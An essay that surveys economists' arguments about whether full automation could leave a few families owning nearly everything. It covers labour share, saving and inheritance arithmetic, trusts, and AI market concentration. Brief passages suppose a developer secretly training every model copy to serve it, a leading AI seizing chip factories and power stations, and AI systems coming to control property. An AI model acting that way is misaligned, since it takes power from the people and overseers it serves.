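Some services might lose their value if a machine provided them. A robot could perform a song perfectly, but many concertgoers would still pay to see a singer. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and he includes teachers, nurses, therapists and waiters as well as artists. His opening example is Starbucks, which tried more automation and fewer staff in its cafes, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per cafe.

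Even a mild preference of this kind could have a large effect. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell imagines people who can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. Their satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. The more machine-made goods people have, the less they gain from another one, and the more of them they would give up for a human service. With L fixed at 1, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

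Imas offers evidence that real spending moves in this direction. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As food got cheaper, people spent more on other things, and workers moved into producing them. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. Richer American households also spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

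In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had been involved. The experiment shows that some buyers care who made a picture, but it can't show how much of their income they would spend on human work once many new kinds of goods are available.

The technology writer Ben Thompson makes a broader version of the case in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He expects people to keep wanting human company, human art and human lovers, and expects courtship alone to support an economy. He also points out that displaced farm workers moved into jobs nobody had imagined, and that podcasting didn't exist thirty years ago. But machines couldn't do the jobs those farm workers took. Under full automation, a new job would be safe only if customers wanted a person to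 do it, so the precedent adds little to his point about human company.

Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human workers if machines were much better. He imagines an AI doctor far superior to any human one, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from it because it lacked a human touch. This is convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for sport, because a football match between robots is a different product from one between people.

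Trammell takes the preference more seriously but still expects it only to slow the fall in the labour share. His main reason is that inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers still receive almost none of people's spending, because people bought cars and phones instead. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20%, as other companies invented rivals.

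People's limited time could also reduce demand for human services. An evening spent at a play can't be spent on something else, and the alternatives keep getting better. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse even if the horse were free. Similarly, if machine-made entertainment became good enough, a mediocre human performer might not find an audience even if tickets were free, which is one way wages could fall to zero.

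Some rich people may never tire of owning more machines. In the discussion with Patel, Trammell argued that someone who wants to explore the universe will save more than someone who wants a good life on Earth, and will eventually own most of the wealth. The economy would then mostly produce what that person wanted. Patel gave Elon Musk as an example. Imas replied that earlier industrialists wanted admiration and built libraries, but he had no answer to the possibility that a few exceptions might be enough to end up with most of the wealth.

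Imas also points to today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that this shows only what rich people choose from the goods available now. What someone with forty times the average income bought in medieval England would have been a poor predictor of what an American on $40,000 buys today.

Evidence from computing supports both views. The share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even as the number of transistors has grown enormously, as if people were running out of uses for them. But Patel noted that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had arrived. At least for now, AI seems to have created uses for computing faster than companies could add computing capacity.

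The preference for human work could keep the labour share from collapsing even if machines could do everything, but only if it led people to permanently devote a large part of all spending to human work. Imas makes a weaker claim, allowing that the labour share might fall a long way while remaining substantial. Trammell notes that the money might go mostly to a few stars, leaving everyone else's wages close to nothing as a share of the economy.

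Even a high labour share of this kind would give workers less power than it does today. If every singer, waiter and therapist went on strike, the owners would lose those services, but the power stations and robot factories would keep running.

### Machines that go out of date

Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps from 30% to 70%, but thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that it would rise to 100%. If workers still add something to output, capital's share approaches 100% only if capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour. Investors will keep adding machines only while each new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting.

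AI could make this harder, because the rapid progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. Albrecht considers it plausible that advanced AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year. If savers also want a 3% return, every new machine has to earn 33% of its price each year, however many machines already exist.

In the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital falls as machines accumulate, but never below 11%. If investors require a return of only 8%, they never stop building, and the capital share approaches 100%. If they require 15%, they stop when the capital share reaches 74%. A general strike at that point would still cut output by 45%, so workers would keep considerable bargaining power. If investors require Albrecht's 33%, they would keep building forever only if technology more than tripled what the same machines and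 workers produce.

Such a large improvement isn't far-fetched for AGI, and obsolescence is less of an obstacle to a rising capital share than physical wear. A chip that loses 30% of its price because better chips have arrived can still do as many calculations as before, and next year's investor gets more computing for the same price. Albrecht's argument is strongest if progress eventually slows while machines keep wearing out, or if land or energy runs short. Either could keep the capital share permanently below 100%, whereas a temporary burst of obsolescence would only delay its rise.

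Albrecht's second route to a labour share of zero is for machines and workers to be perfect substitutes. Workers would then keep earning the same wage, as the K/3 + 2L/3 example showed, and their share would fall only as machines multiplied, so Albrecht overstates the effect in saying that labour would become worthless. Both routes therefore depend on how much capital people keep building.

The disagreement affects what governments should do before full automation arrives. Trammell and Patel want to tax capital. Albrecht replies that if savers respond to a tax by building fewer machines, the workers who use those machines become less productive and their wages fall. Lower wages do serious harm while most people live on them but matter much less once they don't, so the best tax policy could change during the transition.

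## How a few families could come to own nearly everything

Once nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, a person's income depends on how much capital they own. The scenario's second condition is that ownership narrows to a few families. Wealth is already very unequal, and Trammell and Patel give good reasons to expect full automation to make it more unequal. It is harder to explain why ownership would narrow to twenty families rather than a hundred thousand.

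### Who owns capital today

According to The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, the richest tenth of American households held nearly three quarters of the country's wealth in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of family finances, and the poorer half held 2%.

The wealth gap grew between 2022 and 2025. Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too* reports that the median wealth of the top tenth rose 19% to $4.94 million, while the median for the bottom quarter fell from $3,800 to $1,700. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports a 31% rise to $3.6 million for the richest tenth. Its figures probably differ because it ranks families by income. AframNews' *Black Family Wealth Falls 25% as Racial Gap Widens, Fed Finds* notes that the survey covers about 4,300 families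 and doesn't follow the same ones over time, so many of the people at the bottom in 2025 may not have been there in 2022.

Estimates of the top tenth's share of wealth vary. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives 59%, while CNBC's *The wealth of the top 1% reaches a record $52 trillion* uses other Federal Reserve data and gives 67%. The most useful figure for this scenario is the share held by the richest thousandth of households, which the Federal Reserve puts at 15%. These households are extremely rich, but there are about 134,000 of them, far too many to meet and decide together how the country should be run.

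The kind of wealth people own matters as much as the amount. If everyone held their wealth as shares in one fund that owned all the country's capital, full automation would raise the American Gini coefficient for income from 0.42 to about 0.75, the present figure for wealth, and leave it there. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help build or run robots, and that very rich people won't want to buy it. The land under it isn't worth much either, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

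Company shares would gain much more from automation, and fewer people own them. The wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the public shares that households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the bottom half hold 1%. The Gini coefficient would be 0.9 even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, so the true figure is probably well above that. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated.

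Trammell and Patel suggest that an income Gini of 0.95 would be possible after full automation, even if nobody saved more or invested better than anyone else. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Without differences in saving or investment returns, inequality would be enormous but stable. Ownership would keep concentrating only if some fortunes kept growing faster than others.

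### Saving more than everyone else

Rich people save a larger part of their income than poor people. As long as most people work, this difference alone doesn't determine who ends up owning most of the wealth, because people with little wealth can also save from their wages. Someone with $10,000 in the bank who saves $5,000 of their pay in a year increases their wealth by half, which a billionaire can rarely do.

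Without wages, people can increase their wealth only by reinvesting what it earns. Suppose capital earns 5% a year. A family that saves 90% of its income then increases its wealth by 4.5% a year, while one that saves half increases its wealth by 2.5%, a gap of 2 percentage points. If capital earns 25%, the same saving rates produce growth of 22.5% and 12.5%, a gap of 10 points. Trammell and Patel expect returns after full automation to be many times higher than 5%, so ordinary differences in saving could widen wealth gaps much faster than they do now.

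A family that starts with 1% of all wealth has 1/99 as much as everyone else combined. To own half, it has to grow 99-fold relative to the rest. With steady growth, the time this takes is the natural logarithm of 99, which is about 4.6, divided by the yearly gap:

| Yearly gap in growth | Years for the family to go from 1% to half of all wealth |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 230 |
| 5 percentage points | 92 |
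| 10 percentage points | 46 |

At 2 points, the family needs to stick to its plan for longer than most countries have existed in their present form, while at 10 points the whole process could happen within one person's lifetime.

The richest 1% of Americans held 22.8% of national wealth in 1989 and about a third in 2025, according to Duren in *As the 1 percent get richer, the average American is still falling*. By the same arithmetic, their wealth must have grown about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Most of the rise seems to have come before 2000. CNBC puts the share at 28% in 2000 and 29% in mid-2025, which implies a gap of only 0.2 points a year, or about 0.6 if the 2025 share is calculated from the dollar totals in the same CNBC article.

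Even these figures overstate how quickly established fortunes have grown. Someone who founded a company in 2005 and joined the richest 1% in 2015 adds to the group's share in 2025 but not in 2000. The data therefore show little sign of a runaway process so far. Trammell and Patel wouldn't expect one, since they think capital accumulation has mostly raised wages until now.

### Earning more on the same money

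Large investors also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments did better than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

Much of this advantage comes from costs that don't grow with the size of the fortune. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to investigate promising private companies. Someone with $1 million can't do it. A family with $100 million would pay 1% of its wealth, and a family with $100 billion would pay 0.001%, so the richer family gains almost a percentage point a year on the other. Beyond $100 billion, there is almost nothing left to save, so this advantage does little to separate the richest family from the tenth richest, even though it puts both further ahead of everyone else.

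Private companies are a second source of higher returns. New firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when the gains go mainly to founders, early employees and a few large investors. Ordinary savers get some of these gains indirectly, for example by owning shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% at the time of Trammell and Patel's essay.

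They expect this share to keep rising, because a growing part of companies' value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess. A factory owner can safely show investors the machines, but an AI company may lose its lead if it shows them how its best model works. Wealthy investors can pay experts to examine the technology in confidence, so they will offer more for the company than the public would. Extreme inequality could also give companies less reason to list on a stock exchange, since they gain little from access to the public's savings if the public has almost none.

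AI might instead make it easy for anyone to assess a company, or to pool a million small accounts into one large investor. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap in returns but doubt it would close the gap entirely. There is good evidence for a gap today, but its size after full automation is a guess. The table shows how much depends on whether it would be 5 points or half a point.

### The end of new fortunes

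New fortunes regularly overtake old ones. A student with no money can start a company, sell investors part of it, and end up richer than any of them. Trammell and Patel think this turnover would end once investors no longer needed human founders, and the static-society essay makes the same argument.

Most people would also lose their means of building modest wealth. Today, young people save from their wages and live on those savings in old age. They leave the next generation more machines to work with, which raises its pay. Without wages, children would start with only what someone gives them. If parents live to 110 and keep everything until they die, their children may be poor until they are 80 and then suddenly very rich.

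Poor countries would face a similar problem. Over the past 75 years they have grown faster than rich ones on average, mainly by bringing in equipment and methods that made their workers more productive. If workers no longer mattered, a country's income would depend on the capital it already had. Some poor countries have valuable minerals, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of those in South Africa. The families who ended up with nearly everything would therefore probably come from countries that are already rich or have a lot of AI infrastructure.

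Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes one way newcomers could still build fortunes. Suppose investments multiply a thousandfold each year in the first years after AI takes off, and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it would have $25 million a year later, while someone who spends it all would have only the next $50,000. People who had been investing for a thousand years would be far richer than those born later, so the main division might be between generations.

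This shows that outsiders with an income could become rich in absolute terms, but not that they could catch up. Someone who began with $1 billion would have $1 trillion after the same year, 40,000 times as much as the thrifty newcomer. The ratio between those two sums would stay the same for as long as both people earned the same return and reinvested everything.

Alexander was replying to the essay on a static society, which assumes that everyone has equally good AI advisers and so earns the same return. On that assumption, the distribution of wealth stops changing and the rich never become fewer. Trammell and Patel reach the more extreme result because they expect saving and returns to keep differing between people. The two essays agree on most of the economics, but these different assumptions lead them to disagree about whether inequality stops growing.

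### What happens when the founder dies

Inheritance has often broken up large fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth of the fortune. Astral Codex Ten describes how the descendants can end up middle-class after a few more generations.

If each heir has two children and the fortune passes down every 30 years, each line of the family loses half its wealth with each inheritance. That is about 2.3% a year, which can be compared with the gap in growth. With four children, the loss is 4.6% a year.

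After 230 years, the family that gained 2 points a year would own half of everything. But it would also have divided its fortune seven times, leaving 128 heirs with about 0.4% each, a smaller share than the founder had. Some of the heirs would probably be estranged from each other.

With a 10-point gap, the fortune grows much faster than inheritance divides it. The family would own half of everything after 46 years. By then the fortune would have been divided only once, so two heirs would own a quarter each. After 60 years the family would own about 80%, split among four heirs with 20% each.

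These calculations assume that heirs marry people with no money. If two heirs with equal fortunes marry and have two children, each child inherits as much as each parent did. Families who wanted to keep their position could arrange such marriages, as royal houses did. Ownership would then stay within the same small group without becoming more concentrated.

New technology could divide fortunes much faster. Alexander mentions artificial wombs and robot nannies, which could let a rich person have thousands of children. Splitting a fortune among a thousand heirs every 30 years would cost each line about 23% a year, more than a 10-point advantage could make up. He doubts this would solve the problem, because only some rich people would have thousands of children. After a few generations, the largest fortunes would belong to the families that hadn't split them.

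Longer lives would have the opposite effect from larger families. A founder who never died would leave no inheritance to divide and could follow the same plan for 230 years.

### Trusts that bind the heirs

A trust can keep a fortune whole while the family grows. The founder transfers the assets to trustees, who invest them as one fund and pay the descendants an allowance. In the 2-point example, the trust would own half of everything after 230 years, and all 128 heirs could live on its payments, but none could sell their part. They would still count as one family under the American rule for family offices, which allows ten generations.

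Trusts also protect the fortune from heirs who would spend it. At present, an heir who wastes everything can find a job, and their children may do well. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation, neither the heir nor their descendants could ever recover. Parents who understood this would have a much stronger reason to restrict what their children could spend, and the families that did so would receive an ever larger share of income.

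Human trustees may steal, lose interest or side with an heir who wants the money now. An AI trustee might be easier to commit to a fixed policy, which could let a founder decide how the family saves and invests for centuries. This would work only if the AI kept following its instructions and courts kept enforcing them. Legislatures have ended similar arrangements before. The fee tail kept land within a line of descendants by preventing them from selling it outright or leaving it to someone else. Most Western countries abolished it between one and two centuries ago.

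Trusts could therefore help a moderately successful family become dominant by preventing its fortune from being divided among heirs, but only if the legal system lets the dead control an ever larger part of the economy.

### Investing by the Kelly rule

A family that saves well and keeps its fortune together can still lose it on a bad investment or fall behind by being too cautious. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk in order to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, which in practice means the fastest long-run growth.

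Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The investor gains the amount staked on heads and loses it on tails. For a bet like this, the Kelly rule is to stake a share of current wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 20% each time. The table shows what $1 becomes after 100 bets with the most likely result, 60 wins and 40 losses.

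| Part of wealth staked each time | Final wealth |
|---|---|
| 5% | $2.40 |
| 20% (the Kelly rule) | $7.49 |
| 40% | $0.78 |
| 100% | $0 |

Someone who stakes 40% of their fortune each time loses money even though the bet is strongly in their favour, because a loss from a larger fortune takes away more than the next win restores. Staking everything gives the highest average result, but almost everyone who tries it soon goes bankrupt. The average is high only because of the minuscule chance of winning a hundred times in a row.

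The Kelly rule is to invest so that your wealth grows as fast as possible over the long run. Trammell and Patel use the general result that if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same investments to choose from, people who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time. They add that the rule isn't best for everyone, since a person with enough to live on might sensibly prefer a safer investment that grows more slowly.

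The result shows what kind of investor ends up richest, but not how many there will be. The rule is public, and any good AI adviser could apply it. If a hundred thousand rich families all followed it with the same investments, their fortunes would rise and fall by the same percentage, and each would keep its share of the group's wealth.

Luck could make some families much richer than others if they made different bets. If one family won 70 of its 100 bets and another won 60, the first would finish with about 58 times as much. Careful investors reduce the effect of luck by spreading their money over many investments, so luck matters most for people with nearly everything in one company, such as its founder.

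This also leaves outsiders a small chance. Trammell and Patel suggest that anyone who isn't already among the richest but wants a noticeable share of future wealth should take unusually large risks. Most would probably lose everything, but a few would succeed, so some new people could join the owners even after nobody could get rich by working.

### From a hundred thousand families to twenty

The richest 0.1% of American households own 15% of the country's wealth. If their wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would own 95% of the total in about 47 years. With a 2-point gap, it would take about 234 years. In both cases, the owners would be a class of more than a hundred thousand extremely rich households.

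To dominate that class, one family would have to keep growing its wealth faster than the others, who also save heavily, have access to private companies and can afford the best advice. CNBC's figures imply that American households owned about $169 trillion in mid-2025, so the family in the example, which starts with 1%, would need about $1.7 trillion at the outset. A family with $1 billion would take about 600 years to reach half of all wealth if its fortune grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, including other billionaires', and about 120 years if the gap were 10 points.

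A sudden gain during the transition to AGI could concentrate ownership much faster. If a family's shares in an AI company rose a thousandfold relative to everything else, the family would gain as much as it would from 345 years of growing its wealth 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. The static-society argument also allows for this, because a few people could become trillionaires shortly before the distribution of wealth froze.

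Federal Reserve governor Barr warned in a speech at Yale that if a few AI firms dominate the market and take most of the returns, the wealth of their managers and owners will surge, the Tribune reports. He added that strong competition between AI firms had so far kept access fairly broad.

But Carvalho suggests that the biggest gains might go to companies that build on AI rather than to its developers. Railways are a precedent, since most of the growth they made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods shipped by rail. If the gains from AI spread to thousands of firms that use it, with millions of shareholders, the transition could produce a larger wealthy class instead of a few trillionaires.

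If one family among a hundred thousand were slightly more patient than the others and always saved slightly more, it would eventually own nearly everything. But even a family that began with 1% of all wealth would need 4,600 years to reach half if its wealth grew only a tenth of a percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. A war, a change in the law or a careless trustee could interrupt the process long before then.

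The number of owners therefore depends mostly on what happens in the few years around the arrival of AGI. Unequal saving and returns could leave the rich as a class owning nearly everything within a lifetime, if the gap were as large as 10 percentage points. But ownership would narrow to twenty families in that time only if a few rich families came out of the transition far ahead of the others.

### Families, foundations, funds or states

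A charitable foundation's fortune could also grow for centuries, since it has no heirs to divide the money and no luxuries to buy. American foundations usually have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but if investments earned 25%, a foundation could do so and still grow by 20%. Trammell and Patel expect family trusts and foundations that spend slowly to receive an ever larger share of income.

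OpenAI originally capped its investors' profits at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its non-profit arm. Alexander thought this structure was about as socially responsible as an AI company's could be, and he criticised OpenAI's plan, announced in December 2024, to change it. If OpenAI had earned most of the world's income under the original terms, the biggest owner would have been a charity, and its board would have held the power that the scenario gives to families.

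A long-lived family trust might come to resemble a foundation in this respect. If 128 cousins receive payments but can't sell the assets, replace the trustees or change the investment policy, whoever manages the trust controls the fortune. The scenario needs at least some family members to keep real control, but the most reliable way to stop them from ruining the fortune is to deny them that control.

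States could also end up as the main owners. Trammell and Patel note that if larger pools of capital always earn more, one owner of everything would be more efficient than many, and that owner could be the state. In some countries, state ownership and family ownership are already hard to tell apart. Their example of an investor with access to private AI companies is the sultan of Oman, who heads both a ruling family and a state.

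A reader of their essay objected that people might not be the owners. Rapid change creates new kinds of capital that existing investors don't know to buy, and AI systems would know far more about these than human investors would. On this view, the human share of wealth would shrink towards zero even if every family saved patiently. This depends on whether AI systems could own property, or control it in practice.

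The advantages of size might also concentrate control without concentrating ownership. If a $10 trillion fund earned higher returns than any small investor could, ordinary people would have good reason to invest their savings in it for a proportional share of the profits. Millions of people could then remain owners and keep most of the income, while one manager, or the AI system advising that manager, decided what the economy built.

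## Whether one AI system would run the economy

The scenario's third condition is that AI is centralised, but a few families could own nearly everything and still run it through many separate AI systems. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether AI tends towards monopoly, though they mostly argue about the market for models. A monopoly in that market wouldn't by itself put one system in charge of the economy.

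### Four meanings of "centralised"

People who call AI centralised may mean that everyone uses one model, that one company supplies the computing power, that one owner holds the productive assets, or that one plan covers all production. Each of these could be true without the others:

| Only one | Example | What there would still be several of |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Twenty families download the same free model, run it in their own data centres and give it different aims | Suppliers of computing power, owners, plans |
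| Supplier of computing power | Twenty families use different models for their own purposes but rent all their chips from one company | Models, owners, plans |
| Owner | One family owns everything but splits it into companies that use different models and data centres and compete with one another | Models, suppliers, plans |
| Plan | Twenty families agree on what each will produce, and each checks the plan with its own model in its own data centre | Models, suppliers, owners |

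Copies of one AI model can act as separate decision-makers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether this is one agent or eighteen, each with its own task and memory. If two families used copies of the same model to bid for the same mine, the copies would be working against each other.

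The scenario requires common control over what the economy produces. A shared model doesn't provide this, unless its developer has secretly trained every copy to serve the developer. A sole supplier of computing power would come closer, because it could shut down the factories of any owner who disobeyed.

### The natural-monopoly dispute

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. For example, if one factory could make all the ping-pong balls the world wanted, a second would be a waste, and competition would push the price down until neither owner could recover the cost of building their factory.

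AI models seem to fit this description. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, but answering one more question costs very little. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman argued that one firm or a handful already controlled parts of the AI supply chain.

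Goldstein and Salib reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that the outcome depends on how large the fixed cost is relative to the market. Their example is a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run, and brings in over $10 billion. Splitting the customers between two equally good developers would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, and both could still make a profit. If training cost $4 billion, one developer could cover its costs from $10 billion of revenue, but two couldn't. The number of developers the market can support therefore depends on whether sales grow faster than training costs. Full automation would help competition in this respect, since the market for AI would then be a large part of the economy.

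A second developer can also spend less than the first did. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a $100 million model would cost about $16 million to train 21 months later. About 21 months after GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek released V3, a better model, and said it had cost just over $5 million to train. That figure excludes the research behind V3, but DeepSeek published its method, so others can now copy it. Goldstein and Salib add that railways wouldn't have been much of a natural monopoly either if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

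Extra computing power also brings smaller and smaller gains. Suppose a model's performance rises with the tenth root of the computing power used to train it. Doubling its performance would then take 1,024 times as much computing, while a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach 79% of the leader's performance.

A model that is 79% as good as the best one may be fine for bookkeeping, but it could be nearly worthless against the best model in a court case if the slightly better system wins almost every time. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) gives direct contests between AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, as one reason AI differs from earlier technologies. Cheap competitors might therefore keep prices low for most customers but be unable to resist the leader in a conflict.

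User data could also lead to a monopoly in AI. A popular product collects more conversations, its developer uses them to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this has mattered less since late 2024, when developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers are easy to check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. Developers can create these problems without many users.

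They allow for an exception, though they consider the evidence for it weak. An AI learning an electrician's work might have to watch real jobs by video and direct the person doing them, and data from users could then matter again. Full automation requires machines to learn this kind of physical work, so the exception matters more for the scenario than for today's market.

Customers may also want different products, such as one model for mathematics and another for writing code. And a head start hasn't guaranteed success so far. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the newly invented transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it.

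If competition lasts, AI companies could become enormous without making their owners very rich. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045 in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion and a profit margin of 1%. Their combined profits would be $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output. Each company could still be powerful despite its small profits, because its revenue would equal about 1.5% of world output.

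### A lead that keeps growing

AI could become centralised without being a natural monopoly if one developer's AI became good enough to improve itself, as in Hadshar's Apex story.

If automated research speeds up progress, a follower could fall much further behind in capability even if its delay stays the same. Suppose the follower always reaches the leader's level four months later. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 26% more capable. If automated research makes capability double every month, the leader is 16 times as capable.

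The follower could still catch up by stealing the leader's model or copying its methods. Progress might also slow once researchers had found the easy improvements and needed more chips, which take longer to make than software. To run the economy, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to gain control of chip factories, power stations and mines. It might buy them, or give their owners advice so good that they came to depend on it.

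This is probably the most plausible way for a single system to emerge, but it is the hardest to test, because past competition between developers relied mostly on human researchers.

### Pooling capital

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) expect AI to favour large pools of capital. Suppose a chemist publishes a result that could lead to a better battery. Today, an alert engineer with little money might be the first to see its value and could raise funds to develop it. If AI alerted everyone to its value within an hour, the advantage would go to whoever could pay for a factory immediately.

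Investors might then earn the most by pooling their money and letting a few people or AI systems decide how to use it. Each merger would make the combined pool more profitable than its parts, which would encourage another. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme result a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most financial and market power.

Their position paper has no model or data to show that returns would keep rising with size, and they acknowledge that the evidence on whether larger pools of capital earn more has so far been unclear. If the battery factory cost $5 billion, a fund with $10 billion could build it as easily as one with $10 trillion, and there could be thousands of such funds. The argument is stronger for projects that only the largest fund could afford. Even then, the result would be one investment manager, who might use several AI models and rent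 computing power from several companies.

### Government support

Governments might prefer a single developer because one laboratory is easier to guard than five. Carvalho expects officials to favour a few firms, and Hadshar's story puts all American AI development under one council.

Security could also be a reason for governments to keep several AI suppliers. An article by the LPE Project lists risks to national security among the dangers of monopoly and mentions TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. A government whose army, courts and tax office all used one company's AI would have no alternative if the system failed or the company refused an order.

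State support would also be more likely to produce one system per great power than one for the world. Epoch AI finds that American developers have built every leading model since 2023, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. An American family unhappy with its central system might get little help from China, but the owners of each system would have a rival they didn't control.

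### Competition between developers so far

Epoch AI also tracks which model scores highest on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led longest, for 98 days.

This makes competition between companies look livelier than it was. OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI stayed in front for at least 194 days in a row. Some leads were also smaller than the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0. Both estimates could be wrong by several points, so it isn't clear which model was better.

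Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures are good evidence that no developer has yet gained a lasting monopoly on capable models. They are weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most AI research. They could also leave out a private lead, because a developer might use its best model internally for months before outsiders can test it.

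Cheap models could help small firms compete. Sharp and colleagues suggest that start-ups could use agents for work that once needed a large staff. But they point out that even a free model needs chips to run on and people who know how to use it. If one family had a million chips and another had a hundred, the first could run 10,000 times as many copies of the same free model.

### Who owns the computing power

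Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than the market for models, and increasingly so. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the data don't cover every owner. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google owns about 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, around three quarters of it from chips Google designed itself.

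The companies with the best-known models often own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google therefore rents chips to a company whose models compete with its own. Because ownership and use differ so much, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates how much computing power five leading developers use.

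Even if the leading model changed often, one cloud company could hold power over every developer if they all depended on it. The LPE Project article warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over its customers' models. Barnett (2026) replies that the large platforms compete with one another at every stage of the supply chain, and he sees little reason yet for antitrust action. For now, a developer that Google turned away could still go to Amazon or Microsoft. The developer would have far fewer options if the five companies merged or agreed on whom to refuse.

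Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and mention ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC. They don't predict whether that concentration will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Even if their case against a monopoly in models is correct, someone could still gain control of the hardware.

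The data on chips also don't show that a few families are taking over. The five large owners are public companies with many shareholders, and they own a small part of the world's farms, mines and factories. Controlling computing power would let these companies control the economy only once everything else in it depended on computing power.

### What prices do

Someone who owned every chip would still have to decide what each mine, farm and factory should produce. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner could do this.

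The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that rational economic calculation would be impossible under socialism. Suppose a railway could go through a mountain or around it. The tunnel needs more steel and engineers, and the detour needs more land and fuel. A private company adds up the prices and picks the cheaper route. If the state owns all the steel and land and nobody trades them, they have no prices, and a planner can't directly compare tonnes of steel with acres of land.

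The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that the state could set prices itself. Officials would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower it for anything left over, and factory managers would choose the cheapest method at those prices. In a 1967 essay, he added that a computer could now solve the necessary equations in under a second.

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that this missed the main difficulty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that much of what an economy runs on is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", a passage quoted in a From the New World essay on AI monopolies. A shipper may know, for instance, that a half-empty vessel is leaving tomorrow. By the time a planner had collected such facts, many would be out of date. Prices let people respond to such facts without knowing them. In Hayek's example, when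 tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

### How much of the problem is computing

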